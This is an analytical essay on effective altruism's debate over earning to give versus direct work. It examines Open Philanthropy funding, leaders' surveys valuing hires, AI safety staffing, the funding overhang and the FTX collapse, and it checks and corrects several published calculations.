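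About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff before the extra $1.2 million arrived, and six of those eight went fairly well. Dario Amodei, an adviser who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in the first round for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy thought would otherwise have been rejected. Ten advanced and four won grants. If Open Philanthropy was right, one well-informed adviser got about half as many projects funded as the extra money did.

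Todd's remaining evidence was weaker and came mostly from conversations with people who ran or funded organisations. Tyler Alterman and Roxanne Heston had asked 15 leaders which talent needs were most pressing, but an organisation about to run out of money could also have answered by listing its vacancies. Todd quoted Holden Karnofsky's remark that GiveWell was "a little bit money heavy and knowledge poor", but Karnofsky was describing only his own organisation in 2013 and added that this might be temporary. Todd did not name the billionaires, so nobody else could ask them what they would fund. A funder who sees too few good researchers may also just be unimpressed by those who apply, and the applicants they reject still lack money.

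When 80,000 Hours informally surveyed organisations at EA Global, the movement's main conference, the average respondent said it was only slightly more short of people than of money. Someone who recruited for MIRI objected to classifying problems as shortages of either people or money. MIRI found excellent mathematicians harder to get than donations, but its salaries were far from competitive with industry's, and with dependable funding it could have run university seminars and a training programme to increase the number of candidates.

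This evidence makes it likely that an outstanding AI safety researcher could get a salary funded in 2015. It supports much less strongly Todd's broader claim that most of the causes effective altruists favoured were more short of talent than of money.

### How many donors does one worker need?

Wildeford (2015) had already replied to the July poll in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term*, suggesting that 50 percent of the movement should do so, and perhaps as much as 80 percent. (Wildeford's surname was Hurford at the time.) He estimated how much money one direct worker can put to use and divided it by what one donor gives to get the number of donors each worker needs.

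For his high estimate, he used the Against Malaria Foundation, which had two full-time staff and could use about $5 million more, or $2.5 million per person. In a survey of effective altruists, those who earned to give donated $9,500 a year on average, so each worker at the foundation would need 263 donors. For his low estimate, he used GiveDirectly, which had 25 staff and could use as little as $1 million more, and the $56,000 a year that 80,000 Hours' donors hoped to be giving within three years. He then tried a third approach, assuming donations pay only for salaries and overheads of about $50,000 a worker.

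| Case | Money one worker can use | Yearly gift per donor | Donors per worker | Share who should earn to give | Wildeford's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | $2.5 million | $9,500 | 263 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| GiveDirectly, low estimate | $40,000 | $56,000 | 0.71 | 42% | 29% |
| Salaries only, optimistic gifts | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Salaries only, average gift in 2014 | $50,000 | $16,500 | 3 | 75% | none |

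The 29 percent in the second row should be 42 percent. Wildeford correctly worked out that GiveDirectly needs one donor for every 1.4 workers, which makes donors one person in 2.4, but he seems to have subtracted 0.71 from 1 instead. The mistake weakened his own case, since even his most pessimistic inputs imply a share of donors nearly three times the poll's.

Another mistake made his argument look stronger. He wrote that if only 15 percent of people earned to give, each would have to donate over $330,000 a year to cover everybody else's salary. With 85 workers to every 15 donors, the figure is about $283,000, which is still far more than almost all of the donors gave.

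The bigger difficulty is that the calculation assumes that people who earn to give pay for everything. If the 15 percent in the poll each gave $16,500, the average that 80,000 Hours had found for 2014, they would cover about 6 percent of the other 85 percent's salaries. If their gifts rose to $56,000, as they hoped, they would cover about 20 percent. The poll result therefore makes sense only if foundations, universities, companies and governments pay for the other 80 to 94 percent. That was a reasonable expectation in AI safety, but much less so for a new charity that no large funder had looked at. Wildeford had heard people express surprise three times that a project he was raising money for wasn't already funded.

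One commenter pointed out that people in politics, journalism or academia may neither donate much nor need the movement's money, and thought the right share was 25 to 50 percent each for donors and direct workers. The two sides were also answering different questions. Wildeford was thinking of everyone in the movement, including people with jobs they didn't want to leave, and acknowledged that the poll was about unusually able graduates who would consider anything. The survey behind his $9,500 figure counted anyone who earned $60,000 and gave a tenth of it. The commenter suspected that 80,000 Hours meant something closer to earning $100,000 and giving away half.

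In his November essay, Todd replied that the result depends on the choice of charity. GiveWell recommends the Against Malaria Foundation because it can absorb a lot of money with hardly any staff. If Wildeford had picked GiveWell or the Future of Humanity Institute, he would have concluded that nearly everyone should do direct work. This is a good reply, but the same objection applies to Todd, whose conclusion depends on a list of causes that includes AI safety and biomedical research. A person has to decide which problem matters most before choosing between 15 percent and 80 percent.

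Todd accepted as much by making two exceptions. He said funding was the main problem for anyone who thought nothing was better than cash transfers to the world's poorest people, because GiveDirectly could use enormous sums. MacAskill had likewise allowed that such a person would want more than 10 percent to earn to give. Todd's second exception was factory farming. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators, which does for animal charities roughly what GiveWell does for health charities, had told him that vegan advocacy groups had many enthusiastic volunteers and no money to hire them. But Todd thought the development of meat substitutes could be shorter of people than of money, since companies and universities could pay for that work.

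### How the forecasts turned out

Todd expected the shortage of people to get worse over the next two to five years. He thought donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold within a couple of years, and that Open Philanthropy would go from giving tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. He knew of nothing that would increase direct work at the same pace.

The first forecast probably comes from 80,000 Hours' *How many extra donations have we caused?*, an update on its largest donors. From their answers, 80,000 Hours estimated that everybody earning to give had donated $1.5 million to $3 million over four years and would donate $30 million to $60 million over the next three. Two people with shares in startups accounted for about 80 percent of what the surveyed donors planned to give. The shares had a 50 percent chance of ending up worthless, and even if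 they kept their value, the owners might not be able to sell them in time.

The increase was nowhere near that large. *ea donations* (2016), a blog post, quotes the movement's 2015 survey, in which 316 people who planned to earn to give had donated $2.7 million in 2014. Thomas, writing up the 2017 survey, reported that 405 such people donated $4.2 million in 2015 and $5.7 million in 2016. The total roughly doubled in two years, and the average per person rose by about 63 percent, from $8,600 to $14,000. Both surveys relied on volunteers and included people who hadn't yet started earning to give. One respondent to the 2017 survey reported giving more than $1.9 million in 2016, so missing a single rich donor could change the totals a good deal. The median donation among non-students on this path was only about $800 in 2016, although many of them may have been saving to give later.

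Todd was right about Open Philanthropy. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), he put its grants at about $30 million a year around 2014 and 2015, and at $200 million to $300 million by 2017. It then held its giving steady for several years while it evaluated its progress and hired more staff. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* reports that it recommended over $200 million in 2019, and its *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* puts its annual giving above $750 million. These totals also cover malaria, farm animals, criminal justice and many other causes, so they overstate what was available for AI.

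Being right about Open Philanthropy mattered far more. A tenfold rise from $2.7 million would have added about $24 million a year, but the actual rise was about $3 million. Open Philanthropy's annual giving grew by at least $170 million over roughly the same period.

The forecast about people is harder to score. Todd estimated in 2021, mostly off the top of his head, that the central organisations had about doubled their staff since 2015. Money committed to the movement had grown from around $10 billion to $46 billion, of which $16.5 billion was the FTX founders' paper wealth. But the money donors gave away each year had grown only from $160 million to $420 million, roughly in line with the number of people. Much of the growth in committed money had come in 2020 and 2021. Between 2017 and 2019, in the middle of the period his forecast covered, Todd had thought the number of people might be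 catching up with the money.

The number of people doing direct work in AI safety eventually grew much more than tenfold. Todd had doubted only that direct work could grow so much within a few years, and a decade is long enough to train many researchers. Someone who started a doctorate in 2015 because of the shortage would have finished in a much more crowded field.

### What the new advice meant for someone interested in AI

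The essay listed the people needed for work on AI risk: researchers first, along with managers and operations staff for their institutes, and people who understood policy. Todd suggested a PhD, a think tank or the civil service as ways into the field. He wanted everyone in these roles to have what he called an effective altruist mindset, which he considered crucial to their motivation and their judgment about what to work on.

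He still recommended earning to give for people who were exceptionally good fits for quantitative trading or for founding a technology company, who were already doing well on that path, or who were so unsure which cause to support that it made sense to save the money and decide later. Donating also suits people who want to devote only part of their effort to helping others, because someone can give away 30 percent of a salary but would struggle to do 30 percent of a research job.

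A year after the poll, MacAskill still thought 15 percent was about right, but worried that the wrong people were switching. He disclosed that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he was then running, relied partly on donors who earned to give. In his example, Jane can donate $100,000 a year or write eight research papers, while Joe can donate $50,000 or write three papers of the same quality. Jane is better at both, but for each $100,000 donated, she gives up eight papers and Joe gives up only six, so if one of them is to earn to give, it should be Joe.

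The example also shows who should switch to research first when money becomes plentiful. If a paper is worth less than $12,500 to the field, both should donate. Above that value, Jane should do research, and Joe should join her only once a paper is worth about $16,700. Joe can't tell from a general announcement that the field needs people more than money whether a paper is worth that much.

MacAskill advised people with the strongest prospects as donors, such as quantitative traders, to wait a year or two and see how others responded. Only about 10 percent of people at EA Global planned to earn to give in the long term, already below his figure of 15 percent. He encouraged software engineers who would be happy with either path to think seriously about direct work. He made an exception for people who were worried about AI safety and could work on it at an AI lab. He thought they should plausibly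 do that even if the alternative was an excellent trading job.

Few people had that option. According to AI Impacts, MIRI was the largest technical research group in the field at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind was probably second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had only just joined. A field that small could badly need another excellent researcher and still have no job for nearly all the graduates who read that it was short of talent. In later years, 80,000 Hours tried to correct the misunderstanding that a talent shortage meant there were jobs for most of these readers.

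## What did it mean that organisations valued a hire in the millions?

Much of the misunderstanding came from two surveys in which leaders of effective altruist organisations put a monetary value on their staff. In August 2016, 80,000 Hours had asked 16 organisations whom they needed to hire and how short they were of talent compared with funding. Its report, *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017), said that ten of them wanted generalist researchers. The first of the two surveys was a more extensive version that 80,000 Hours ran a year later. Thirty-eight people took part, most of them at a meeting of the movement's leaders in Oakland, California, and Robert Wiblin wrote up the answers in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). The second, in June 2018, had 37 participants, and Benjamin Todd and Howie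 Lempel described it in 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018).

For the 2018 question, leaders thought of a typical recent hire and said how much financial compensation they would need to receive today to be indifferent to that person "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". They answered once for a junior hire, such as a research assistant or web developer, and once for a senior one, such as a director of research. In the slightly different 2017 version, leaders imagined that the person had become available three years later.

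| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, mean | $1.2 million | $1.05 million |
| Senior hire, median | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Senior hire, mean | $7.6 million | $7.4 million |
| Talent constraint (0 to 4), mean | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Funding constraint (0 to 4), mean | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The dollar amounts cover three years, so the median junior hire of 2018 was valued at $150,000 a year, not much more than the $125,000 that Jeff Kaufman could give away from his job at Google. The 2017 median was $83,000 a year, well below what a donor like Kaufman could give. Hardly anyone, however, could donate the $1 million a year that a senior hire was worth.

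A few enormous answers pulled up the means. Leaving out one reply cuts the 2017 mean for senior hires from $7.6 million to $3.6 million. About 24 people answered, so that reply must have been roughly $100 million. Medians are less affected by such answers, but the median for senior hires still tripled in a year, and 80,000 Hours suspected that some respondents had the previous year's results in mind.

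Wiblin's survey also asked how much more good each organisation would do with twice the money, or with twice as many applicants of the same quality. The averages, weighted by the organisations' size, were 28 percent for money and 49 percent for applicants. If we treat doubling the applicants as doubling the staff, then by the formula used earlier, one more person is worth about 1.6 times an organisation's spending per head. At $100,000 a head each year, that is $480,000 over three years. This estimate is crude, and probably too low because most applicants never become staff. It is close to the junior median of 2018 but far below the $10 million or more that nine of 27 leaders named for a senior hire.

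### Who answered

Gertler (2019), in *EA Leaders Forum* ("EA" stands for effective altruism), reported the next survey, which 33 of 56 recipients completed. It gave no dollar values for hires. On a scale that now ran from 1 to 5, organisations rated themselves about 3 for talent constraint and 1 for funding constraint, where 1 meant that costs never held them back in practice. These are probably the most common answers rather than averages, because Gertler found that views had hardly changed since 2018, and the 2018 averages convert to 3.8 and 2.5 on the new scale.

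In all three years, Open Philanthropy had more people in the sample than any other named organisation: five, four and then six. It was a grantmaker, so its staff were unlikely to report a shortage of money. Small organisations that depended on donations had a different experience. Wildeford, who had co-founded Rethink Charity, a group of research and outreach projects, had no trouble finding junior staff and was turning down strong senior applicants. Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save, which raises money for poverty charities, said a lack of money kept it from adding staff. Rethink Charity was not invited to the 2019 meeting. A respondent to the 2017 survey had already questioned how well it represented the movement's leaders, in a comment on 80,000 Hours' announcement of the results.

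In the 2017 report, Wiblin also warned that organisations supported by people earning to give could run short of money unless they found new donors, and that little might be left over for new projects. Twenty-two of these donors expected their combined donations to grow by 28 percent a year, from $11.1 million to $38.7 million in five years, but many of the organisations they supported had been growing by more than 50 percent a year.

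### A past hire and the next applicant

Readers wanted to know why organisations that valued their staff so highly kept rejecting people who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in October 2018 with *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*. Its main answer was that leaders had estimated the value of staff who had already proved themselves, whereas the next hire might not work out.

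The organisations had made roughly 30 to 50 hires in the previous year, or about two each. Most had fewer than 30 staff. Y Combinator, a programme for startups, had advised 80,000 Hours to hire slowly, which it did. An organisation of 20 people that limits its growth to 20% a year can make four hires. It might pay a great deal to get a better person for one of those places, but nothing for a fifth hire. Managers also feared the damage that one disgruntled employee can do to a small team, and they didn't trust new staff with important work until they had supervised them for some time.

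A commenter named Alex pointed out that nearly all of these were reasons to earn to give, because a donor needs no training and takes up no manager's time. 80,000 Hours countered that a donation spent on new staff runs into the same problems. Alex thought organisations that were already growing as fast as they could would instead spend the donation on higher pay, advertising or grants to others.

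Todd tried to estimate the correction by assuming that leaders had allowed for the time spent managing a hire but not the time spent recruiting them. If recruiting takes a month of a senior person's time, and that month is worth five months of a junior's, the value of a junior hire over three years falls by about 14 percent, from $450,000 to roughly $390,000. Recruiting time alone doesn't explain much, but failed hires could matter more, since 80,000 Hours thought that a substantial fraction of new staff leave early and cost more than they contribute. If a third of hires contributed nothing, the figure would drop to $260,000, or $87,000 a year, which would mean that Kaufman should have kept his job.

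The person who wrote the survey question conceded in the same discussion that its framing had probably been a mistake. It had seemed easier for leaders to judge a colleague they knew than to predict how a future search would go. In the later *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, leaders estimated how much more their first-choice candidate was worth than their second choice, which is closer to what an applicant needs to know. The averages were $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one, less than a tenth of the 2018 means. Different people answered, six years later, so the change in wording can't explain the whole drop, but I would be surprised if it didn't explain a lot of it.

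The organisations did not bid up salaries either. One leader told 80,000 Hours in 2017 that a 50 percent raise might increase hiring by 10 percent. The leader said it would also add about 30 percent to total costs, because existing staff would need the raise too. An organisation spending $1 million a year on ten people would therefore spend another $300,000 a year to gain one more. The median value placed on a senior hire, $333,000 a year, would just have justified that cost, but the median for a junior hire was far too low. Others worked under pay limits set by their institutions, or believed that the people they wanted didn't exist, whatever the salary.

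### Nine misconceptions

In November 2018 80,000 Hours admitted that it was partly to blame for the confusion and listed nine misconceptions about talent gaps. Its corrections were roughly these:

1. Fields lack specific skills, not talent in general.
2. Shortages are a matter of degree, and donations still help a field that mainly needs people.
3. An organisation can be short of both people and money, or of neither.
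4. Each problem has its own shortages.
5. Many of the important jobs are in universities, governments and companies.
6. An organisation can value its recent hires highly and have better things to do than hire more.
7. A shortage of some skill doesn't make the jobs easy to get.
8. Raising salaries doesn't always help.
9. Shortages can change quickly.

The surveys support the last point. Operations, the work of running an organisation's offices, budgets and hiring, got 23 mentions in 2017 and 41 in 2018, when it topped the list. 80,000 Hours published an article and two podcasts about the shortage. By 2019 operations had fallen further than any other skill. Web developers had been in demand in 2016, but a year later no leader listed them among the needs of the wider movement. Anyone who spent two years retraining based on one of these lists was taking a considerable risk.

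The first correction matters most for earning to give. Software engineering was the most common kind of experience among members who answered the movement's 2019 survey, yet leaders had mentioned software development only six times in 2018. Software engineers are also among the people best placed to donate. They took "the movement needs talent" as a reason to quit their jobs, but many of them had reason to stay if the movement needed managers and policy experts. 80,000 Hours continued to recommend that people whose skills didn't match the gaps earn to give.

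### What applicants met

Three months later, a person who had ranked 16th among some 6,000 German medical students published *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) under a pseudonym. The applicant, who had eight peer-reviewed papers, had applied for 20 positions in twelve months and received no offers. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, including 50 hours on one for a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute. The applicant had understood the movement to be saying that it desperately needed people, but concluded after 20 attempts that it had meant capable people.

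The applicant's results were a little less bleak than they look from the total. The applicant withdrew from three of the 20 processes, one employer decided not to hire anybody, and one application was for a grant. In at least four cases the applicant, a strong candidate competing with other strong candidates, reached the final stage. Another applicant replied with a log of 101 hours spent on applications in 2018, including rejections from Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. This person did get offers, including one from the same programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, after spending 30 hours on that application.

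Employers' figures from large hiring rounds also show that most applicants were rejected. Open Philanthropy wanted five researchers in 2018 and had more than a hundred strong applications from people who shared its aims. It interviewed 59, offered 17 a three-month trial and hired five. The Effective Altruism Foundation received 66 applications in two weeks for two posts. 80,000 Hours estimated that a typical process accepts 1 to 10 percent of applicants, so even an employer three times as keen to hire as usual would reject most of them. However, acceptance rates are a poor measure of how hard a job is to get. One reader noted that Walmart in Washington had accepted about 2.6 percent of applicants, and an applicant mainly needs to know how good the best ten candidates are.

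I think a commenter on 80,000 Hours' October post best reconciled the surveys with these stories. The commenter said organisations would take almost everyone who met a very high standard for senior roles, such as leading a research group, but had plenty of able applicants for junior roles and too few managers to supervise them. The commenter imagined Alice, a 23-year-old management consultant who hears that the movement needs good people, gives up a promising career and ends up applying for job after job.

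Urging more people to apply also takes up their time. The medical student's applications took about 15 hours each on average. At that rate, a hundred extra applicants would use about nine months of one person's working time, which is worthwhile only if the employer finds a much better candidate among them. 80,000 Hours replied that it knew of people who had nearly not applied and had then done very well in the job, and that it suspected employers still missed many others.

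### Was vetting the real shortage?

*EA is vetting-constrained*, posted in March 2019 under the name "EA person", offered a different explanation. It argued that the movement had billions of dollars and many capable people looking for work, but too little capacity to judge which people and new projects deserved the money. If funders expanded their vetting, they could support more organisations, which could employ the people whom established ones turned away.

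The leaders' own answers give some support to this. One wrote in 2017 that the difficulty was coming to trust and train people, not a lack of people who could eventually do the work. In 2019, the limits leaders mentioned most often, apart from money and talent, were the capacity to manage staff and to bring in new ones. 80,000 Hours had also seen some jobs attract so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the top ones apart. Then, as far as anyone can tell, whoever gets the job adds little over the runner-up, and a large donation would probably do more.

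But vetting needs people with good judgement, whom the 2017 leaders had asked for most. A shortage of vetting is therefore a shortage of one kind of worker, and giving the existing funders more money wouldn't fix it. A donor who knows a small project well can do some of the vetting personally, an advantage of earning to give that the surveys couldn't measure. The post offered the argument as an impression and invited readers to prove it wrong.

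*The career and the community*, also from March 2019, called the phrase "talent-constrained" very misleading. In April, 80,000 Hours added a notice to both of its survey reports. The notice repeated the point about specific skills and warned that the reports could mislead anyone who didn't also read the organisation's clarifications. In May, 80,000 Hours added that the precise sums were not a reliable guide for job seekers, funders or employers.

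### Each cause has its own balance

Averages across the whole movement hid large differences between causes. 80,000 Hours considered global health significantly shorter of money than work on global catastrophic risks. One rough tally from the period put the shortfall in global poverty at about ten people and $86 million, which would take 1,720 donors each giving half of a $100,000 salary. For AI, the same tally put the shortfall at about 50 people and very little money, since many projects were turning away even large funders. The figure of 50 was a guess, but it was large for such a small field.

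Whether a cause was shorter of money or people could also change quickly. In 2015 Todd had singled out factory farming as a cause that lacked money. Two years later Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for farm animals, thought the field had become shorter of people, largely because Open Philanthropy had started funding it. A sceptic replied that animal charities paid so badly that their shortage of people was mostly a shortage of money. Bollard also directed so much of the field's funding that a donor who disagreed with his priorities could still find plenty to fund.

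The dollar values leaders put on hires also depended on their views about causes. The median leader in 2018 thought a donation to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, did about 33 times as much good as one to the movement's global development fund. In a 2017 survey of 1,450 ordinary members, 41 percent named poverty as their top priority. Someone who shared that view had little reason to accept the leaders' estimates of how much money a hire was worth.

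### The price of an AI safety researcher

Only five of the 37 people in the 2018 survey worked at organisations devoted to AI, one each at AI Impacts, DeepMind, MIRI, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. DeepMind belonged to Google and did not need donations. The general ratings of talent and funding are therefore weak evidence about AI safety.

Leaders also answered a separate, more relevant question about how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add a person to the community who could get a particular job. For technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, the median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. The median was also $2.5 million for an AI-related post as a senior security official in the US government, and $1.43 million for research on AI strategy. These amounts cover a whole career rather than three years, though the difference may be smaller than it looks. Half of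 the leaders would have swapped their last good hire for two equally good people arriving two years later or sooner, which implies that they discounted future staff by about 41 percent a year. At that rate, nearly two thirds of a career's value falls in its first three years.

Todd and Lempel warned that the answers depended on what respondents thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. A respondent who thought it would fund health programmes thirty years later would put a higher dollar value on a hire than one who thought it would fund AI grants the next year.

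Kaufman's $125,000 a year, continued indefinitely and discounted at 16 percent, the median leader's rate for future donations, is worth about $780,000 today. A technical researcher, valued at $2.5 million, was worth roughly three such donors. So a person with an offer from one of these groups in 2018 had good reason to accept it, unless the leaders' guesses were more than three times too high. With only 18 hurried answers, we can't rule that out. The valuations also applied only to people who could already get the job. No survey measured what a safety group would pay for one more applicant who had just missed out, and far more of the people deciding whether to earn to give in those years were in that position.

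## What did FTX's money, and then its loss, do to career advice?

In July 2021, Todd counted $46.1 billion that donors had committed to effective altruism, in a tally for 80,000 Hours. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy accounted for $22.5 billion, and the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange barely two years old, for $16.5 billion. Everyone else, including GiveWell's regular donors and people who had got rich on other cryptocurrencies, accounted for the remaining $7.1 billion. Todd put the number of active members of the movement at about 7,400.

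Todd called the figures extremely rough, and in 80,000 Hours' cross-post on the Effective Altruism Forum he added that he hadn't checked them with the donors. The FTX entry was the least reliable. It relied on a private funding round that had just valued the company at $18 billion. Todd warned that this value could easily fall by 80 percent in a crash, and that the founders couldn't sell much of their stake without driving down the price, but he barely discounted their wealth. For members of Giving What We Can, he assumed that 80 percent would drop out, so their $2.3 billion in pledges counted for only $0.5 billion. The same discount would have cut the FTX entry to $3.3 billion.

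### The overhang sum

Todd used these totals to argue that the movement had a funding overhang, meaning more committed money than the available people and projects could use well. His illustration assumes that donors employ 30 percent of the members at $100,000 each and that a fund can pay out 2 percent of its value every year forever. In 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 people, wages would have used $75 million of the fund's $200 million annual payout, leaving $125 million unused. For 2021, he rounded up to $50 billion and 7,500 people, which left $775 million a year unused. The last two rows of the table use his unrounded estimates, with and without FTX.

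| | Money | Members | Income at 2% | Wages for 30% | Overhang per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $10 billion | 2,500 | $200 million | $75 million | $125 million |
| 2021, rounded by Todd | $50 billion | 7,500 | $1,000 million | $225 million | $775 million |
| 2021, unrounded | $46.1 billion | 7,400 | $922 million | $222 million | $700 million |
| 2021, without FTX | $29.6 billion | 7,400 | $592 million | $222 million | $370 million |

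Leaving out FTX removes just over a third of the money but nearly half of the overhang, because the wage bill stays the same. The remaining overhang of $370 million is still about three times the 2015 figure. But money per member is a better guide to the career choice, because the value of one more person depends on that ratio in the formula used earlier. It was $4 million in 2015, $6.2 million in 2021 with FTX, and $4 million without it. On Todd's numbers, which he called semi-made-up, FTX accounted for all of direct work's gain relative to donating since 2015.

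Todd thought that 2 percent might be too cautious. A career lasts about 30 years, and a fund that only has to last that long can pay out 3 or 4 percent. At 4 percent, his overhang for 2021 would be almost $1.8 billion. The 30 percent may also be too high, since he estimated from a 2019 survey that about 650 people, a tenth of the movement's active members, worked at its organisations.

The cost of a worker matters more. If each worker counted cost $300,000 a year, AI Impacts' rough figure for a safety researcher at an AI company, the 2015 overhang would become a shortfall of $25 million. In 2021 there would be a surplus of about $256 million with FTX and a shortfall of $74 million without it. A movement hiring at AI companies' rates therefore needed FTX's money, but one hiring at nonprofit rates had plenty without it.

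The calculation also combines all the money into one pool that pays only for wages, although many donors would rather buy malaria nets. Todd thought the overhang was clearest in work on humanity's long-term future, including AI risk, and in building the movement itself.

For anyone thinking of leaving a job, the most important assumption was that donors would spend the income. The FTX founders were giving only millions a year in 2021 and hadn't yet set up a foundation. Todd later said that talking about an overhang had probably been a mistake, because it made fundraising sound easy when funders still turned down most projects.

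### Advice for a rich movement

Todd concluded that the movement most needed people who could turn money into projects: researchers with ideas for big projects, founders and managers to run them, and grantmakers to choose among them. He said a new donor would typically have to give over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million, to be as valuable as one more person who was good at one of these jobs. For support staff, such as research assistants and operations specialists, he put the figure at $400,000 to $4 million.

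These were one adviser's intuitions. They imply that someone who could donate $125,000 a year, as Kaufman did, should aim for a leadership job if her chance of getting one is above about 4 percent, even if she achieves nothing when she fails. But few young professionals can tell whether their chance is 4 percent or 1 percent.

The support jobs were scarce. Todd counted about 40 posted over two months in 80,000 Hours' top problem areas, or perhaps 240 a year. He guessed that about 1,000 members early in their careers were looking for one, and he told readers to have a backup plan.

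He had mixed feelings about earning to give. FTX's success was arguably a huge vindication of the idea, he wrote, but so much new money also made other people's donations less valuable. He encouraged people early in their careers to look at other options first. He asked those already earning to give to consider switching, especially if they had no chance of an extreme payoff, such as from selling a startup. People with unusually high earnings, personal constraints or no suitable alternative could reasonably stay. The advice now supported earning to give most for people who might become extremely rich and least for donors like Kaufman, who had been its standard example.

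By the following spring, Bankman-Fried's fortune alone was estimated at $24 billion. MacAskill (2022), in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, called for "judicious ambition". He recalled that in 2013 the movement's staff worked in a badly lit basement on starting salaries of £15,000. He wrote that frugality had made sense then, but saving time now mattered more than saving money, and projects that could absorb large sums were worth more than small ones that used each dollar slightly better. He estimated that the movement's wealth would return about $2 billion a year, and thought that even this return would be enormously challenging to spend well in fields like AI risk, where few organisations could use so much.

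MacAskill gave a toy example of how to spend the money. A funder makes 100 grants of $100,000, and 99 of them achieve nothing. The last one reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20 percent more good per dollar than the funder's next best option. The grants cost $10 million in total, and the extra good is worth $20 million.

The example works only if the funder still has the $100 million when the results come in. Otherwise it has spent $10 million to find a project it can't afford, and the hundred teams it funded need new work. MacAskill warned that the movement's funding could shrink a lot, "especially if FTX crashes", but he thought the movement should prepare above all for having even more money, because it would achieve more in that case. This is reasonable advice for a foundation, which loses little by preparing for growth. An employee deciding whether to give up a secure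 salary has more reason to prepare for the crash.

### Betting with money meant for charity

Todd's exception for people who might become extremely rich rests on an argument about risk. Someone saving for herself should usually prefer a certain $1 million to a one-in-ten chance of $20 million, because the first million would improve her life far more than the twentieth. But a cause that already has billions can do almost twenty times as much with $20 million as with $1 million, so the gamble is worth about $2 million to it, twice as much as the safe choice. On this view, a donor should take risks that would be foolish if she were earning for herself, such as founding a company that will probably fail.

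The movement's finances seemed to support this, since a handful of people had provided or promised most of the money. MacAskill calculated that spending $200 on a retreat would pay for itself if it had more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of inspiring somebody to earn and donate $100 million. He also imagined that only one of Giving What We Can's 7,000 members, Bankman-Fried, ever gave anything, and that he gave his whole fortune. The average pledge would then be worth $2 million, about 30 times an early estimate that some people had thought too optimistic. (Dividing $24 billion by 7,000 actually gives $3.4 million.) Six months later, the same calculation gave roughly zero. Because the average depended on one person, it was little help in predicting what the next 7,000 members would give.

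Diminishing returns weaken the case for risk when the donor is as large as FTX, but not by much. If the good a movement does grows with the square root of its money, the FTX founders need about a 55 percent chance of winning for a double-or-nothing bet of their $16.5 billion to break even. A donor betting $1 million needs barely more than 50 percent. Todd also warned that the movement's big donors had made similar bets. He estimated that FTX shares and the cryptocurrency Ethereum were about five times as risky as Facebook shares, and advised smaller donors to invest in something else.

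The more serious flaw is the assumption that the worst outcome is zero. MacAskill wrote in the same 2022 essay that a company set up to make money can generally do no worse than go bankrupt, while a project that aims to do good can do almost unlimited harm. Bankman-Fried had set up FTX to make money, which he said he would give away, and billions of dollars belonging to its customers went missing.

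Suppose that a venture has a 10 percent chance of producing $10 billion for charity and a 20 percent chance of failing in a way that costs its customers $8 billion. The expected loss of $1.6 billion is larger than the expected donation of $1 billion, but a founder who believes that a donated dollar does ten times as much good as a dollar in a customer's account will still think the venture worthwhile. Counting the customers' losses in the calculation is therefore not enough of a safeguard. The better objection is that the money belongs to the customers. Unlike investors in a risky company, depositors have not agreed that they may lose their money, and a founder who gambles with it is stealing, no matter what he plans to do with the winnings.

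The founder's arithmetic is also suspect, because he will lose his fortune if the answer is no. In November 2022, Karnofsky, who was then leading Open Philanthropy's work on these risks, asked himself whether fraud could be justified if it raised huge sums for good causes, and answered "No."

None of this is a reason to criticize a programmer who takes a startup's shares instead of a higher salary, because if the company fails, she loses only pay she chose to risk.

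80,000 Hours had a long connection with Bankman-Fried. MacAskill gave a talk on earning to give at MIT in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student there, and the organisation later profiled him as a model for others. In May 2022 MacAskill still praised him for being vegan and driving a Toyota Corolla, reasoning that hard living is a credible sign of moral commitment because insincere people struggle to sustain it. But driving a modest car is little hardship for a man with $24 billion, so it was weak evidence of Bankman-Fried's commitment.

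### Grants promised, cancelled and reclaimed

The FTX Future Fund, which supported work on humanity's long-term prospects, launched in February 2022. According to Fortune (2022), the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion, and had awarded $160 million by 1 September. That was large next to the $420 million a year that Todd had estimated for the whole movement, but less than 1 percent of Bankman-Fried's supposed wealth.

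Fairly little of the fund's money went to AI. By the middle of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for work on AI, worth about $20 million in total. More than 100 outside "regrantors" had budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to spend on projects they knew about, and the fund typically approved their choices within three days. Sempere noted in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had also led a $580 million investment in Anthropic, many times larger than all their AI grants combined.

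Some members worried about the effect of so much money. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an essay that looks back on this period, quotes an April 2022 post about people who boasted of getting grants by pretending to care about a cause. The same post criticised a programme offering $50,000 scholarships with no conditions. The Future Fund was more selective than these stories suggest, at least with strangers. It received over 1,700 applications during its three-week open call and funded 69 of them, or 4 percent.

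FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before the filing. In an open letter that Fortune quoted, they wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to.

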